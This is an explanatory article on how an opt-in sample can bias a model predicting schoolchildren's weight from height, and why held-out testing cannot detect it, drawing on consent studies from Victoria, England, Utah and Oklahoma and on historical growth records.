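# Hidden dataset bias that held-out testing cannot detect: the example of predicting schoolchildren's weight from height

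## What is the height-and-weight example, and what is a held-out test for?

Hidden dataset bias is a systematic difference between collected data and the population of interest that does not show in the data. It matters a lot in machine learning, where a computer fits a rule, or model, to a set of examples and people then apply it to cases outside that set. Developers usually check a model on examples they set aside beforehand. This check works well against one common fault, but it doesn't protect against a skewed collection, because the examples set aside come from the same collection.

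A simple example, predicting schoolchildren's weight from their height, is enough to show the problem. This teaching example has no known author, but its elements are common. *Linear Regression*, an online course chapter, includes an exercise in which students split the records of 236 schoolchildren into two parts and predict weight from measurements such as height.

### The school

A school wants to estimate any pupil's weight from their height. The nurse writes to every family and invites the children to a measuring session. Some families agree, some decline, and some never answer. The children who turn up form an opt-in sample, meaning that they or their parents actively agreed to the measurement.

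A teacher enters the children's heights and weights in a spreadsheet and sets aside a fifth of the children at random. The teacher uses the other four fifths, the training data, to fit a straight line that predicts weight from height. For the held-out test, the teacher uses the line to predict the weights of the children set aside and compares the predictions with the weights the scales showed. The predictions are off by a few kilograms, about as much as they were for the training children. The model has passed by the ordinary standards of the field, and the school starts using it for everybody.

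"Everybody" is the target population: all the children in the school, measured or not. The children who declined to take part are in neither part of the spreadsheet. Suppose that children who are heavy for their height declined more often than the rest (the evidence on whether they do comes next). Then the spreadsheet has too few heavy children at a height of, say, 140 cm, so the average weight at that height is too low. The line is too low as well, and on average it underestimates weight for the school as a whole. Testing on the held-out children cannot reveal this, because they also agreed to take part.

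*Types of Bias*, an exercise page in Google's machine-learning course, gives a similar example. Engineers fit a model of staff turnover to a survey sent to all employees. Across the company, 15% of employees skip the survey, but more than 80% of dissatisfied employees do. The model underestimates turnover by more than 20%. The engineers discover this only after several years of use, and they learn the reason from exit interviews. Like the school example, this case is invented, but it is realistic that the correction came from outside the survey.

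### Fitting a line and scoring it

The teacher's method is linear regression. It assumes a rule of the form

weight = a + b × height

and chooses the two numbers a and b that suit the training data best. "Best" needs a definition, and the usual one runs through the residual: a child's actual weight minus the weight expected for that height, which here is the weight on the line. A child of 39 kg where the line gives 36 kg has a residual of +3 kg. Linear regression picks the a and b that make the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible. Squaring stops positive and negative misses from cancelling, and it makes one miss of 6 kg count for as much as four misses of 3 kg.

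The same squares supply the score. The root-mean-square error, or RMSE, is the square root of the average squared error:

RMSE = √( average of (actual − predicted)² )

Taking the square root converts squared kilograms back to kilograms, so an RMSE of 3 kg means the model's errors are typically about 3 kg. Squaring removes the direction of the errors, so a model that is 3 kg too low for every child has the same RMSE as one that is 3 kg too low for half of them and 3 kg too high for the other half. The signed residuals of the training children don't reveal a consistent error in one direction either, because a least-squares line with a free constant a always makes them add up to zero, whichever children are in the training set.

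The word "regression" goes back to Francis Galton, the Victorian statistician, who studied how far tall parents have tall children. In *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature*, he used the heights of 930 adult children from 205 sets of parents and found that the children deviated from the average by about two thirds as much as their parents did. After trying for a long time to get such records, he obtained them by advertising prizes, worth £500 in all according to *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, so his data came from an opt-in sample. He kept the purpose of the inquiry out of his prospectus "lest a bias should be given to the returns". This was a sensible precaution against families shading their answers, but it did not control which families chose to answer.

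### A model that memorises

We hold some children out of the fitting because a model can get a perfect score on its training data and still be a bad model. For example, we can compare the line with a "memoriser" on four training children and four held-out children who happen to have the same four heights (the numbers are made up). The memoriser stores the training children and, for any new child, returns the weight of the stored child closest in height.

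| Height | Training child | Held-out child | Prediction of the line | Prediction of the memoriser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 cm | 21 kg | 28 kg | 24 kg | 21 kg |
| 130 cm | 33 kg | 27 kg | 30 kg | 33 kg |
| 140 cm | 39 kg | 33 kg | 36 kg | 39 kg |
| 150 cm | 39 kg | 44 kg | 42 kg | 39 kg |

The least-squares line through the four training children is weight = 0.6 × height − 48. Its prediction for each child is off by 3 kg, so its training RMSE is 3 kg. The memoriser predicts all four weights exactly, so its training RMSE is zero. Anyone choosing between the two on training scores would choose the memoriser.

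On the held-out children, the line now predicts better than the memoriser. The line's predictions are off by 4, 3, 3 and 2 kg, an RMSE of about 3.1 kg, which is hardly worse than before. The memoriser's are off by 7, 6, 6 and 5 kg, an RMSE of about 6 kg. A child's weight depends on much besides height, such as build or what the child had for lunch. The memoriser stores the effects of these other factors as part of each training child's weight, then predicts that same weight for a new child of the same height, for whom those factors are different.

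This fault is overfitting. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization*, a textbook chapter, defines it as fitting the training data more closely than the underlying distribution, the wider pattern the data came from. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, makes the point more generally with the nearest-neighbour method, of which the memoriser is the simplest version. Its training error is always zero, provided no two identical inputs have different answers, because the closest stored example to any training example is itself. Zero training error is therefore no evidence that the model will do well on anyone new.

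Seldin also explains why holding out examples solves this problem. Replacing a training child with another child from the same source changes the memoriser, whereas replacing a held-out child leaves it the same. Held-out children are therefore interchangeable with new children from that source, as training children are not. The model's average error on held-out children differs from the average error to expect on new ones only through luck in the draw.

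This protection lasts only while the held-out children play no part in choosing the model. If the teacher tries twenty models and keeps the one with the best held-out score, that score overstates the model's accuracy, because the teacher selected partly for good luck on those particular children. Seldin advises setting aside another batch of children and leaving their data unused until the end.

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Hardt and Recht, recounts that early researchers in pattern recognition had very few samples and often designed and tested a classifier on the same data. The error could go unnoticed until new samples arrived. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) reports that Bill Highleyman set out many of the principles of the modern practice in a 1959 thesis on recognising handwritten characters, and shared his dataset with other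 researchers by post. In the late 1980s DARPA, the American defence research agency, made scoring on unseen held-out data a standard part of the projects it funded. The method, which was designed to catch models like the memoriser, spread from there.

### The assumption behind the test

The phrase "from the same source" has now come up several times, and the whole example turns on it. Freiesleben and Zezulka separate the score a tester can compute, which is the average error on the held-out examples, from the quantity the tester wants, which is the average error over an endless supply of new cases. They give three conditions under which the first is a good estimate of the second:

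- the held-out examples are independent of the model, so nobody used them to fit it;
- they are independent draws from one distribution, the same one that the new cases will come from;
- there are enough of them to keep chance variation small.

At the school all three hold, provided that "new cases" means more children of the kind who agree to take part. The teacher kept the held-out fifth out of the fitting and drew it at random from the volunteers, and in a large school a fifth is plenty. The resulting RMSE is therefore a sound estimate of how well the line would predict the weights of further volunteers. But the school wants to know about all its pupils, which requires the further premise that the children who declined weigh about the same as volunteers of the same height. Drawing the held-out fifth at random makes it resemble the rest of the spreadsheet but does not affect whether either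 part resembles the school as a whole.

This is easy to miss because introductory advice tends not to distinguish the two kinds of similarity. Google's *Overfitting*, another page of the company's course, lists as a condition for good predictions that the training set, test set and real-world data be statistically similar, and recommends shuffling the data thoroughly before splitting it. Shuffling makes the training and test sets similar to each other, but it cannot make them more like real-world data, because it cannot add children whom the nurse never weighed.

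*Statistical Learning*, a chapter of Princeton University lecture notes, gives an example that is close to the school's but differs in just this respect. In an imagined study, researchers predict weight from height, weekly exercise and calories eaten, using 200 residents of the town of Princeton, with 160 for training and 40 held out. The average squared residual is 100 in both groups, so the typical error is 10 lb. Because the researchers drew the 200 at random from all 31,000 residents, the held-out error also applies to the town, though there is some risk of an unlucky draw, as in opinion polls. It does not apply to the people of Timbuktu, or to the few residents taller than seven feet. If the researchers had put up a poster and weighed whoever came, they could have calculated the held-out error in the same way, but they would have had no good reason to extend it to the town.

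The error caused by missing data is easy to measure when somebody does have the data for everyone. *Intro to machine learning*, a lecture from an introductory statistics course at Stanford, fits a line that predicts first-year college grades from admission-test scores, using 1,000 students, and gets an RMSE of 0.66 grade points. The lecturer then refits the line using only students whose high-school average was below 3.0. The new line tends to predict too low for students with better school records, and its RMSE over all 1,000 students rises to 0.75. The lecturer could calculate the second figure only because he or she had kept the other students' grades, and the school has no such records for the children who declined.

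### What "bias" means here

*Data Bias and Fair ML*, a University of Illinois lecture by Hoiem, lists five technical meanings of "bias." Three of them could come up at the school, and they call for different remedies.

A model can be too simple for its data. Children's weight does not rise with height in a perfectly straight line, so a straight line will be somewhat off at some heights even if the nurse measures every child. Machine-learning textbooks call this error bias, as in the "bias-variance trade-off". A more flexible curve fixes it. Ordinary testing can detect it because the straight line makes avoidable errors even on the children it was fitted to.

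"Algorithmic bias" usually means unfair treatment of people because of race, sex, religion or similar characteristics. If the school used its predictions to decide which children to send to a dietitian, and the errors fell mostly on one ethnic group, the complaint would be about fairness. A skewed sample can cause this kind of unfairness. Hoiem's example is a face-recognition system, trained mostly on white faces, that wrongly matched a Black woman to a robbery suspect; the police arrested her when she was eight months pregnant. But a skewed sample doesn't always lead to unfair treatment, which can also happen when a model is fitted to complete and accurate data on the whole population.

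The school's problem is a skewed sample, and that is what "bias" means from here on. Google calls this selection bias in its course glossary, and uses "non-response bias" or "participation bias" for the kind that arises when people decline to take part. Whether a sample is skewed depends on its purpose. The same spreadsheet would be a good sample if the school only wanted to predict the weights of children who volunteer, but it is a poor sample of the whole school. Collecting more data in the same way would not fix this. If the nurse repeated the invitation in a hundred similar schools and the same sort of children stayed away, the line would be estimated more precisely but would still predict the wrong weights for the schools as a whole.

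## Do heavier children really stay out of school weighings?

The school example assumes that children who are heavy for their height decline to be weighed more often than the rest. This is hard to check in real children, since nobody weighs the ones who decline. The closest thing to a direct test comes from Victoria, Australia, where researchers weighed children in the same districts in two consecutive years and changed the form of consent in between. *Active (Opt-In) Consent Underestimates Mean BMI-z and the Prevalence of Overweight* (Strugnell, Orellana and colleagues, 2018) compared the two rounds.

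### Two rounds of weighing in Victoria

In 2013 a child took part only if a parent signed and returned a form. In 2014 every child took part unless a parent returned a refusal form or the child refused. The 2014 children are therefore an opt-out sample, which includes children whose parents never replied. Almost everything else stayed the same. In both years the team picked primary schools at random in the same 26 local government areas and invited all children in grade 4 (about 9 to 10 years old) and grade 6 (about 11 to 12). Trained staff measured the children, who wore light clothing and no shoes.

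Under opt-in consent, 856 of 2,357 eligible children (36.3%) took part, compared with 2,557 of 2,959 (86.4%) under opt-out consent. (The paper's results section gives 84.4% for opt-out, but its abstract and the counts give 86.4%.) The researchers obtained heights and weights for 813 and 2,419 children, respectively. The rounds were only about nine months apart, too little time for Victoria's children as a group to become noticeably heavier, so a large difference between the samples would have to come mainly from who took part.

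The researchers compared the children by body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. BMI rises as children grow up, so a value that makes a girl overweight at seven, such as 19, is ordinary at fourteen. The researchers therefore converted each child's BMI to a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) it lies above or below the middle value for children of the same age and sex. They used the World Health Organization (WHO) growth reference for this comparison. A z-score of 0 is the middle of that reference, +1 or more counts as overweight, and +2 or more as obese.

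| Group | Mean BMI z-score, opt-in | Mean BMI z-score, opt-out | Obese, opt-in | Obese, opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All children | 0.506 | 0.662 | 9.8% | 14.3% |
| Girls | 0.402 | 0.643 | 7.4% | 13.8% |
| Girls, grade 4 | 0.379 | 0.734 | 7.7% | 16.0% |
| Girls, grade 6 | 0.428 | 0.547 | 7.0% | 11.4% |
| Boys | 0.624 | 0.680 | 12.6% | 14.8% |
| Boys, major cities | 0.720 | 0.609 | 14.1% | 13.8% |
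| Boys, inner regional | 0.547 | 0.745 | 11.8% | 15.1% |
| Boys, outer regional | 0.487 | 0.841 | 9.7% | 19.8% |

Overall, the opt-in children were lighter for their age. To see whether chance could explain this, Strugnell and colleagues drew 10,000 random samples of 813 children from the opt-out group and found that every sample had a higher mean z-score than the opt-in group.

This procedure makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is, because it treats the opt-out children as if they were the whole population and ignores the resemblance between children at the same school. The researchers acknowledge both points. A rough allowance for both, using their own figure for the resemblance, about doubles the standard error (the typical size of a chance difference). The overall gap is then a little over two standard errors and the gap for girls is nearly three, so chance is still an unlikely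 explanation, especially for the girls.

If the opt-out sample represents all the children, these figures also roughly show the selection rule, meaning how a child's chance of entering the data depended on their characteristics. About a quarter of obese children took part in the opt-in round, compared with a little under two fifths of the others. Most children in both groups stayed out, and obese children did so only somewhat more often, but that difference lowered the measured obesity rate by nearly a third.

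### From z-scores to kilograms, and to a line

The WHO reference makes it possible to put the largest gap among the girls into kilograms. For a girl of exactly ten, the middle BMI is 16.6, and the threshold for overweight, one standard deviation up, is 19.0. At a height of 140 cm these correspond to 32.5 kg and 37.2 kg, so one standard deviation in this range is worth about 4.7 kg. The gap among grade 4 girls is 0.734 − 0.379 = 0.355 standard deviations, and

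0.355 × 4.7 kg ≈ 1.7 kg.

By the same conversion, the gap for all children together comes to about 0.7 kg.

The 1.7 kg figure may be too low, because each step on the scale covers more kilograms towards the top. At a height of 140 cm, the step from overweight to obese is about 7 kg, and the opt-in round had too few obese girls. They made up 7.7% of grade 4 girls in that round, compared with 16.0% in the opt-out round.

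Like the researchers in the English and American studies below, Strugnell and colleagues measured BMI and the prevalence of overweight and obesity. They did not fit a line predicting weight from height, but it is reasonable to infer from such results that the line would come out too low, because a lower BMI at the same height means a lower weight. However, the z-scores compare children of the same age, who differ in height, and heavy children of this age also tend to be tall. Some of the missing heavy girls were therefore probably tall. Losing a tall girl of ordinary build removes a point from the upper end of the line without lowering the line at 140 cm, so the shift at a given height could be smaller than 1.7 kg. Anyone with the individual records could settle this by fitting the line to each round.

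### Where the pattern breaks down

Boys as a whole showed no clear bias. Their gap was 0.056 standard deviations, and about 15% of the random samples had a mean as low as the opt-in boys' or lower. In the major cities the difference was reversed, with 42.4% of opt-in boys overweight or obese against 35.8% of opt-out boys. Strugnell and colleagues report no evidence of bias in this group, which is true of its obesity rate but a generous reading of the overweight figures. With so many subgroups and an understated margin of error, one reversed result could well be chance. If it isn't, a city school that fitted a line to volunteers would overestimate the weights of its boys, and adding a kilogram to correct for the usual bias would make the predictions worse.

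Strugnell and colleagues suggest that girls feel more social pressure about their bodies, which might explain the difference between the sexes, but they did not test this. The explanation must also account for why the gap is much larger in grade 4 than in grade 6, when one might expect girls to become more self-conscious with age. Perhaps the parents' worries matter more than the child's at nine.

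The bias also didn't reliably shrink as more children took part. Among boys in outer regional areas, the number measured under opt-in was 53% of the number measured under opt-out, compared with 29% in the major cities. Yet the gap in obesity between opt-in and opt-out was far larger among the regional boys, at about 10 percentage points. These percentages are a crude measure of participation because they depend on which schools agreed to take part each year, and the regional opt-in figure is based on only 62 boys. But regardless of these figures, a sample can include most of the children and still be skewed if the few who stay away are unusual enough.

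The two rounds also took place in different school terms, October to December in 2013 and July to September in 2014. English research on five- and six-year-olds found that z-scores fell by about 0.008 a month over the year. Over three months, that would be a fall of 0.024, about a sixth of the overall gap. Strugnell and colleagues knew of no such effect in older children.

A larger worry is that the 2014 sample was incomplete too. About two thirds of the schools approached declined. In the schools that agreed, about 14% of eligible children didn't take part, and another 138 took part but had no height and weight recorded. If the families who opted out had heavier children, the true average for Victoria is above 0.662, and the opt-in sample was further off than it appears, by an unknown amount.

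### England, Utah and Oklahoma

England comes closer to weighing everyone. Under a national mandate, local councils measure children at ages 4 to 5 and 10 to 11 unless the parents object, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *National Child Measurement Programme* guidance. NHS England's *National Child Measurement Programme, England, 2023/24 School Year* treats the results for 2005/06 as unreliable because too few children took part. Participation then rose. Strugnell and colleagues report that analysts estimated the published obesity rate for the older children was 1.3 percentage points too low in 2006/07, when 78% took part. The estimated shortfall was 0.8 points the next year, when 87% took part, and 0.7 points the year after, when 89% did.

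In 2024/25 the programme measured 1,145,893 children, a participation rate of 94.1%, according to Sheffield Hallam University's *England’s latest NCMP results*. Wales reached 94.7% in the same year, the highest in its programme's history, according to Public Health Wales' *Child Measurement Programme annual report 2024 to 2025* (2026). With so few children missing, the remaining bias is probably well under a percentage point. But the year-to-year changes people look for are just as small. Haygarth's *Hundreds of children ‘prescribed weight-loss jabs’, data shows* reports that obesity among English 10- and 11-year-olds rose from 22.2% to 22.8% in 2025/26. That 0.6-point rise is smaller than the shortfall analysts estimated at 89% participation, so the trend is only trustworthy if about the same sort of children stay away each year.

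*Using a Representative Sample of Elementary School Students* (Nellist, Coats and Friedrichs, 2009) compared Utah schools that used opt-in consent with schools in the same project that used opt-out consent. Response was 74.4% in the opt-in schools and 90.7% in the opt-out schools. Obesity rates were lower in the opt-in schools, and the difference was clear for girls and of borderline statistical significance for boys. A statistical adjustment for consent raised the overall obesity rate by 1%. Both the direction and the stronger result for girls match Victoria's, but the design is weaker because school districts and principals chose the form of consent. Districts that insist on signed forms may differ in other ways, including how heavy their children are.

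Mellor, Rapoport and Maliniak (2008), in *The Impact of Child Obesity on Active Parental Consent*, studied whether parents let their children take part in a school survey on healthy eating and physical activity. By Strugnell and colleagues' account, they found that parents of overweight or obese children were more likely to keep their child out. Parents of third graders were also more likely to do so than parents of sixth and seventh graders, which fits the larger gap among younger girls in Victoria. Unlike Strugnell and colleagues, they found no significant difference between boys and girls.

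The exception is Anadarko, a small town in Oklahoma. *Body Mass Index and Blood Pressure Screening* (Moore, Stephens and colleagues, 2006) describes a project that invited all 2,053 pupils in the town's public schools, from kindergarten to grade 12, to have their height, weight and blood pressure measured. In 2001/02 the organisers asked for opt-in consent, and 769 pupils took part. The next year they switched to opt-out consent, and 1,895 of 1,960 pupils took part. Crosbie, Eichner and Moore (2008) found no significant difference in weight between the two groups.

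Strugnell and colleagues give this result less weight because it comes from five schools in one rural town. But its opt-out round missed hardly anybody, so it provides a better basis for comparison than Victoria's. Samples of this size would probably have shown a difference in obesity as large as the Australian one, though they could easily have missed one as small as Utah's. The invitation may have mattered, because a family worried about a child's health has more to gain from a free blood pressure check than from helping a research team. That is a guess, but it would explain how a similar form could attract different families in different places.

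### Asking the teachers

All these comparisons need a second round of measurement that includes more children. Booth, Okely and Denney-Wilson (2011) used a cheaper method, asking teachers to estimate the heights and weights of the pupils who had not taken part. Teachers see every child in the class, whether or not the parents have signed a consent form, so researchers can use their estimates to compare the missing children with the measured ones without having to weigh those who refused.

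Teachers can't judge a child's weight to the kilogram, but if some guesses are too high and others too low, the errors largely cancel in an average over a few hundred children. A consistent error is more serious. If teachers tend to guess low for heavy children, for example, that would hide a difference in weight between absent and measured children. Researchers can check for such an error by having teachers also estimate the weights of some measured children and comparing the guesses with the scale readings. They can then correct the estimates for absent children, provided that teachers misjudge both groups in the same way.

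### When the children can no longer be weighed

Historians who study how children grew in the past have the same problem, but they cannot take a second round of measurements. In *Sample Selection Biases And The Historical Growth Pattern Of Children*, Schneider (2018) checked several collections of old measurements, mostly of height, for signs of who was missing.

Researchers can sometimes identify an unusual group from the records. The Marcella Street Home in Boston took in poor and neglected children, but between October 1895 and June 1896 it also received many boys sentenced for truancy, apparently because the city's new school for truants was already full. The truants were older than the other children and taller for their age. The register recorded why they had come, so Schneider could allow for them. Without that information, the growth of children at the home would have seemed to improve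 suddenly.

In other cases, a second set of records can reveal the bias. During the First World War, the Australian army took nobody under 18, so younger boys lied about their age. The historians Inwood and Maxwell-Stewart matched Tasmanian recruits to their birth records and found that 35.7% of those listed as 18 had given a false age. These boys were shorter than real 18-year-olds, so they lowered the average height of recruits listed as 18. Young men seemed to grow another 1.22 cm between 18 and 19 based on their stated ages, compared with 0.55 cm based on their true ages.

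Japanese school records can be compared with measurements of nearly the whole population, which is even rarer. The government published the average heights of schoolchildren every year from 1900. Nearly all children went to primary school, but in the early twentieth century at most a tenth went on to secondary school. In 1936, 12- and 13-year-old boys in secondary schools were on average 3.55 cm taller than boys of the same age still in primary schools. At 20, male students were 1.9 cm taller than army conscripts born in the same year, and about 95% of young men were measured for conscription. Anyone using the school averages alone would overestimate how much Japanese boys grew in their teens, because the boys who left school were shorter on average.

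The direction of this bias was not obvious in advance. Bleakley and colleagues have argued that employers in nineteenth-century America paid well for physical strength, so the tall, strong boys would have been the first to leave school for work. The remaining pupils would then have been shorter than average, and the bias would have been in the opposite direction.

Schneider looked for an answer in the heights of Boston schoolchildren, which the physician Henry Bowditch collected in the 1870s. Bowditch worked through the schools, so boys who had left for work are missing from his tables. Half of the five-year-old boys had fathers in unskilled work, but fewer than 5% of the 18-year-olds did. When Schneider recalculated the averages with the same mix of occupations at every age, the growth curve hardly changed. This doesn't show that the departures left the averages unbiased, because the recalculation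 assumes that the labourers' sons still in school at 18 were typical of labourers' sons, and Bowditch's figures give reason to doubt that. Among boys with American-born parents, the sons of professionals and merchants were taller than the sons of labourers up to the age of 14, but from 16 onwards the labourers' sons were as tall or taller. Schneider thinks it likely that the healthier and taller labourers' sons had stayed in school, and calls the pattern highly suspicious, though not proof.

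## How can the held-out score stay good when the predictions are wrong?

In Victoria's opt-in round, heavy children stayed away only somewhat more often than the rest. That small difference is enough to make a school's predictions wrong by more than a kilogram, yet the held-out score can be the same as if every child had turned up.

### What the score is an average of

The held-out score estimates the model's error on new volunteers, because the data came from volunteers. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021) warn in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* that such a score poorly estimates the error on a population with a different make-up.

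The school as a whole contains the same kinds of children as the sample, but in different proportions. Take a year group of 100 children, 80 of ordinary build and 20 heavy for their height. Half of the ordinary children come to be measured and a quarter of the heavy ones, so the spreadsheet has 40 ordinary children and 5 heavy ones. Suppose the model's average squared error is 40 for ordinary children and 90 for heavy ones. The held-out test then estimates

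(40 × 40 + 5 × 90) / 45 ≈ 45.6,

whereas the average over the whole year group is

(80 × 40 + 20 × 90) / 100 = 50.

The teacher could get from 45.6 to 50 without weighing anyone else, by letting each measured child stand in for similar children who stayed away. Overall, 45% of the children came. An ordinary child had a 50% chance of coming, so that child's error gets a multiplier of 0.45/0.50 = 0.9. A heavy child's error gets 0.45/0.25 = 1.8. The average over the 45 measured children becomes

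(40 × 0.9 × 40 + 5 × 1.8 × 90) / 45 = 50.

The same works for any model and any measure of error, as long as every kind of child has some chance of coming:

error on the target population = average over the sample of (m × error),

where m = (share of all children who opt in) / (chance that a child of this height and weight opts in).

Statisticians call m an importance weight, but "multiplier" is less confusing in an example about kilograms.

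The teacher can work out the top of the fraction, because the school knows how many children it has and how many came. To work out the bottom, the teacher would need to know how many heavy children there are in the year group, but the spreadsheet contains only the five who came. Its 45 rows would be the same whether the year group had 20 heavy children or 11. If there are 20, the multipliers are 0.9 and 1.8. If there are 11, heavy children came about as often as the others, so both multipliers are close to 1 and the held-out score is right.

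When the multipliers are known, the method works well. FINRA's *Countering Sample Bias*, a programming tutorial from the body that oversees American stockbrokers, simulates a country of four million people and fits a line that predicts years of education from age. Region 1 has 80% of the population but supplies only 30% of the survey answers. The average squared error is 33.1 on held-out respondents and 63.3 on people who weren't surveyed. Multiplying each held-out squared error by 2.66 for region 1 and 0.29 for region 2 gives an average of 63.8, close to the correct 63.3. But the sample differed from the country only in its mix of regions, and the tutorial takes the population of each region as given, whereas the school has no such count of its heavy children.

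### The school in numbers

The following case is invented, but its numbers are close to Victoria's. Suppose that for all the children in a school

weight in kg = 0.7 × height in cm − 63 + r,

where the residual r follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 7 kg. A child of 140 cm weighs 35 kg on average, and about two thirds of children of that height weigh between 28 and 42 kg.

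Each child opts in with probability

0.36 × exp(−0.03r).

A child of exactly the expected weight has a 36% chance of coming, a child 10 kg heavier has a 27% chance, and a child 10 kg lighter has a 49% chance. (The formula gives a probability above 1 for children more than 34 kg lighter than expected, but no child is that light.) Overall, 36.8% of the children come. By the thresholds for a ten-year-old girl, a child of 140 cm counts as obese from about 44 kg. About a quarter of the obese children come, compared with a little under two fifths of the others, and these rates are similar to those in Victoria.

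To find out what the opt-in children look like, multiply how common each residual is in the school by the chance that a child with that residual comes. The bell curve is proportional to exp(−r²/98), where 98 is twice the variance of 49. Leaving out constant factors, the product is

exp(−r²/98) × exp(−0.03r) = exp(−(r² + 2.94r)/98).

Completing the square turns r² + 2.94r into (r + 1.47)² minus a constant, so the product is proportional to

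exp(−(r + 1.47)²/98).

This is the same bell curve with the same width, moved down by 1.47 kg. The shift is the strength of the selection times the variance, 0.03 × 49. Height does not appear in the calculation, so the shift is the same at every height, and the opt-in children follow a straight line with the original slope:

weight = 0.7 × height − 64.47.

With enough children, the teacher's spreadsheet gives this line. The fit looks good because the points scatter evenly around the line by 7 kg, just as the whole school scatters around the true line. The held-out RMSE is therefore 7.00 kg, the same as if the teacher had measured everybody and fitted the true line.

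On the whole school, the teacher's line has an RMSE of

√(7² + 1.47²) ≈ 7.15 kg.

A teacher who somehow obtained this second figure would probably not worry about it. The systematic error adds only 2.16 to an average squared error of 49, because squaring makes small errors contribute little compared with the large ordinary differences between children. The average signed error, the mean of actual minus predicted weight, is much more informative. It is zero on the held-out children, +1.47 kg over the whole school, and about +2.3 kg among the children who declined.

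The held-out test ranks the two lines in the wrong order. If the teacher tried the true line, its RMSE on the held-out volunteers would be 7.15 kg, against 7.00 kg for the line that is too low, so the teacher would keep the wrong one. Boeken, de Kroon and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting for Selection Bias and Missing Response in Regression using Privileged Information*, found the same reversal in a simulation with much stronger selection. A curve fitted to the selected cases had an average squared error of 7.56 on test cases selected in the same way, slightly better than the true curve's 7.78. Over all cases, the fitted curve's error was 24.07 and the true curve's was 8.03. Even the correct multipliers raised the estimate of the fitted curve's error only to 16.19, probably because the sample contained hardly any cases from the region where that curve was furthest off.

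### Small shifts and heavy children

An error of 1.47 kg may not matter for a single child, since children of the same height commonly differ by several times as much. It matters more if the school uses the model to estimate how many of its 140 cm children weigh more than 45 kg, perhaps to book a dietitian's time. The teacher draws a bell curve with a scatter of 7 kg around the predicted average of 33.53 kg, when the true average is 35 kg, and finds the share of the curve above 45 kg.

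| Threshold at 140 cm | True share above it | Share the model gives | Part of the group missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 kg | 50.0% | 41.7% | 17% |
| 40 kg | 23.8% | 17.8% | 25% |
| 45 kg | 7.7% | 5.1% | 34% |
| 50 kg | 1.6% | 0.9% | 42% |
| 55 kg | 0.2% | 0.1% | 50% |

With a threshold of 45 kg, the model misses about a third of the children the school is looking for, because moving the curve down by 1.47 kg leaves out everyone between 45 and 46.47 kg. That group is only 2.6% of the children who are 140 cm tall, but just 7.7% of them weigh more than 45 kg. With a threshold near the middle of the curve, the same shift would leave out more children, 8.3% of the total, but half of all the children are above that threshold, so the model would miss only about a sixth of them. Further out, the curve falls so steeply that most of the children above any threshold are only just above it.

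So the model's RMSE is off by about 2%, while its count of very heavy children is off by a third or more. Anyone who judges the model by RMSE alone will greatly overestimate how well suited it is to the dietitian's question.

### Three ways of staying away

How wrong the predictions are depends on how the children are selected. In the previous example, the chance of coming depended on weight, even among children of the same height. Suppose instead that tall children come less often than short ones, whatever they weigh. The children who come are then typical in weight for their height, so the average weight at each height is the same in the sample as in the school. If the true relation is a straight line, the teacher finds the right line, though its upper end is less certain because the sample has fewer tall children.

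If the true relation is curved, the same rule makes the predictions worse. Suppose the average weights at 120, 130, 140 and 150 cm are 23, 28, 34 and 41 kg, so each increase is 1 kg larger than the last. A line fitted to equal numbers of children at all four heights predicts 40.5 kg at 150 cm, which is 0.5 kg too low. If no children of 150 cm come, the best line through the other three heights predicts 39.3 kg, which is 1.7 kg too low. The held-out test cannot detect the larger error, because it has no children of 150 cm either. A more flexible model would help if some tall children came, but if none do, the data are compatible with any curve beyond 140 cm.

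Machine-learning researchers call this situation covariate shift. The inputs, or covariates, have a different distribution in the data than in the population, but the relation of output to input is the same. Dockès and colleagues give an example with real records from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They trained models to predict whether participants smoked, using one sample in which 90% of the people came from the youngest fifth of the participants and another in which 90% came from the oldest fifth. Models trained on the younger sample did worse on older people than models trained on the older sample, and the reverse. A flexible method beat a linear one in every combination, which fits the idea that a rigid model suffers more when the inputs change. (The experiment may not be a pure case of covariate shift, since smoking habits can differ between generations in ways the other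 inputs don't capture.)

A third possibility is that the decision to come has nothing directly to do with height or weight. Suppose half the children belong to a sports club, and at any given height the club members weigh 2 kg less than the school average and the others 2 kg more. Club members are used to changing rooms and half of them come to be measured, compared with a quarter of the others. Two thirds of the sample are then club members, and its average residual is

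(2/3) × (−2) + (1/3) × 2 ≈ −0.67 kg.

The line is too low even though no family considered the child's weight when answering the letter. Among children of the same height, the chance of coming is still related to weight, so for this model the rule selects on the outcome, just as the rule based on weight does. The rule would be harmless if sport had no connection with weight at a given height. If the teacher added club membership to the model as a second input, the rule would depend only on an input, and the predictions would be right for both members and non-members.

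A simulation by Dockès and colleagues shows how unexpected the third variable can be. The task is to predict the volume of a tumour from a scan. In the simulation, the image is simply the tumour's volume plus the dose of contrast agent (a substance doctors inject to make tissue show up) plus some noise. The researchers select patients in three ways:

- If selection has nothing to do with the image or the tumour, the data match the population.
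- If it depends on the image, for example because somebody discards poor scans, the images in the data are unusual, but the relation between image and volume is unchanged. This is covariate shift.
- If patients with a low dose are less likely to enter the data, the relation itself changes, and the predictions are wrong for the population.

Dose is unrelated to tumour size across all the simulated patients, so the last result is surprising at first. The two are related only among patients with similar images. A bright image can come from a large tumour or a high dose, so among patients whose images are equally bright, those with higher doses have smaller tumours. With most of the low-dose patients gone, the model learns to associate each brightness with too small a tumour. Likewise, at the school, we need to check that a characteristic is unrelated to weight among children of the same height,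 not just across all the children.

Statisticians describe these situations with terms that Donald Rubin introduced in 1976 for data with missing values. Boeken and colleagues apply the terms to prediction, and the school's cases fit them as follows.

| Who comes | Fitted line | Name in machine learning | Name for missing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children drawn by lot | Right | No shift | Missing completely at random |
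| Depends on height only | Right if the true relation is straight | Covariate shift | Missing at random |
| Depends on weight given height | Too low | Selection on the outcome | Missing not at random |
| Depends on sport, with members lighter for their height | Too low | Selection on the outcome | Missing not at random, unless the model includes sport |

The name "missing at random" is misleading, since tall children who stay away are not a random group. It means only that, among people with the same recorded inputs, whether a value is missing is unrelated to the value itself. The terms also come from a slightly easier problem, in which the researcher has a row for every person and only some entries are blank. At the school, the children who declined have no row, unless the school has their heights from somewhere else.

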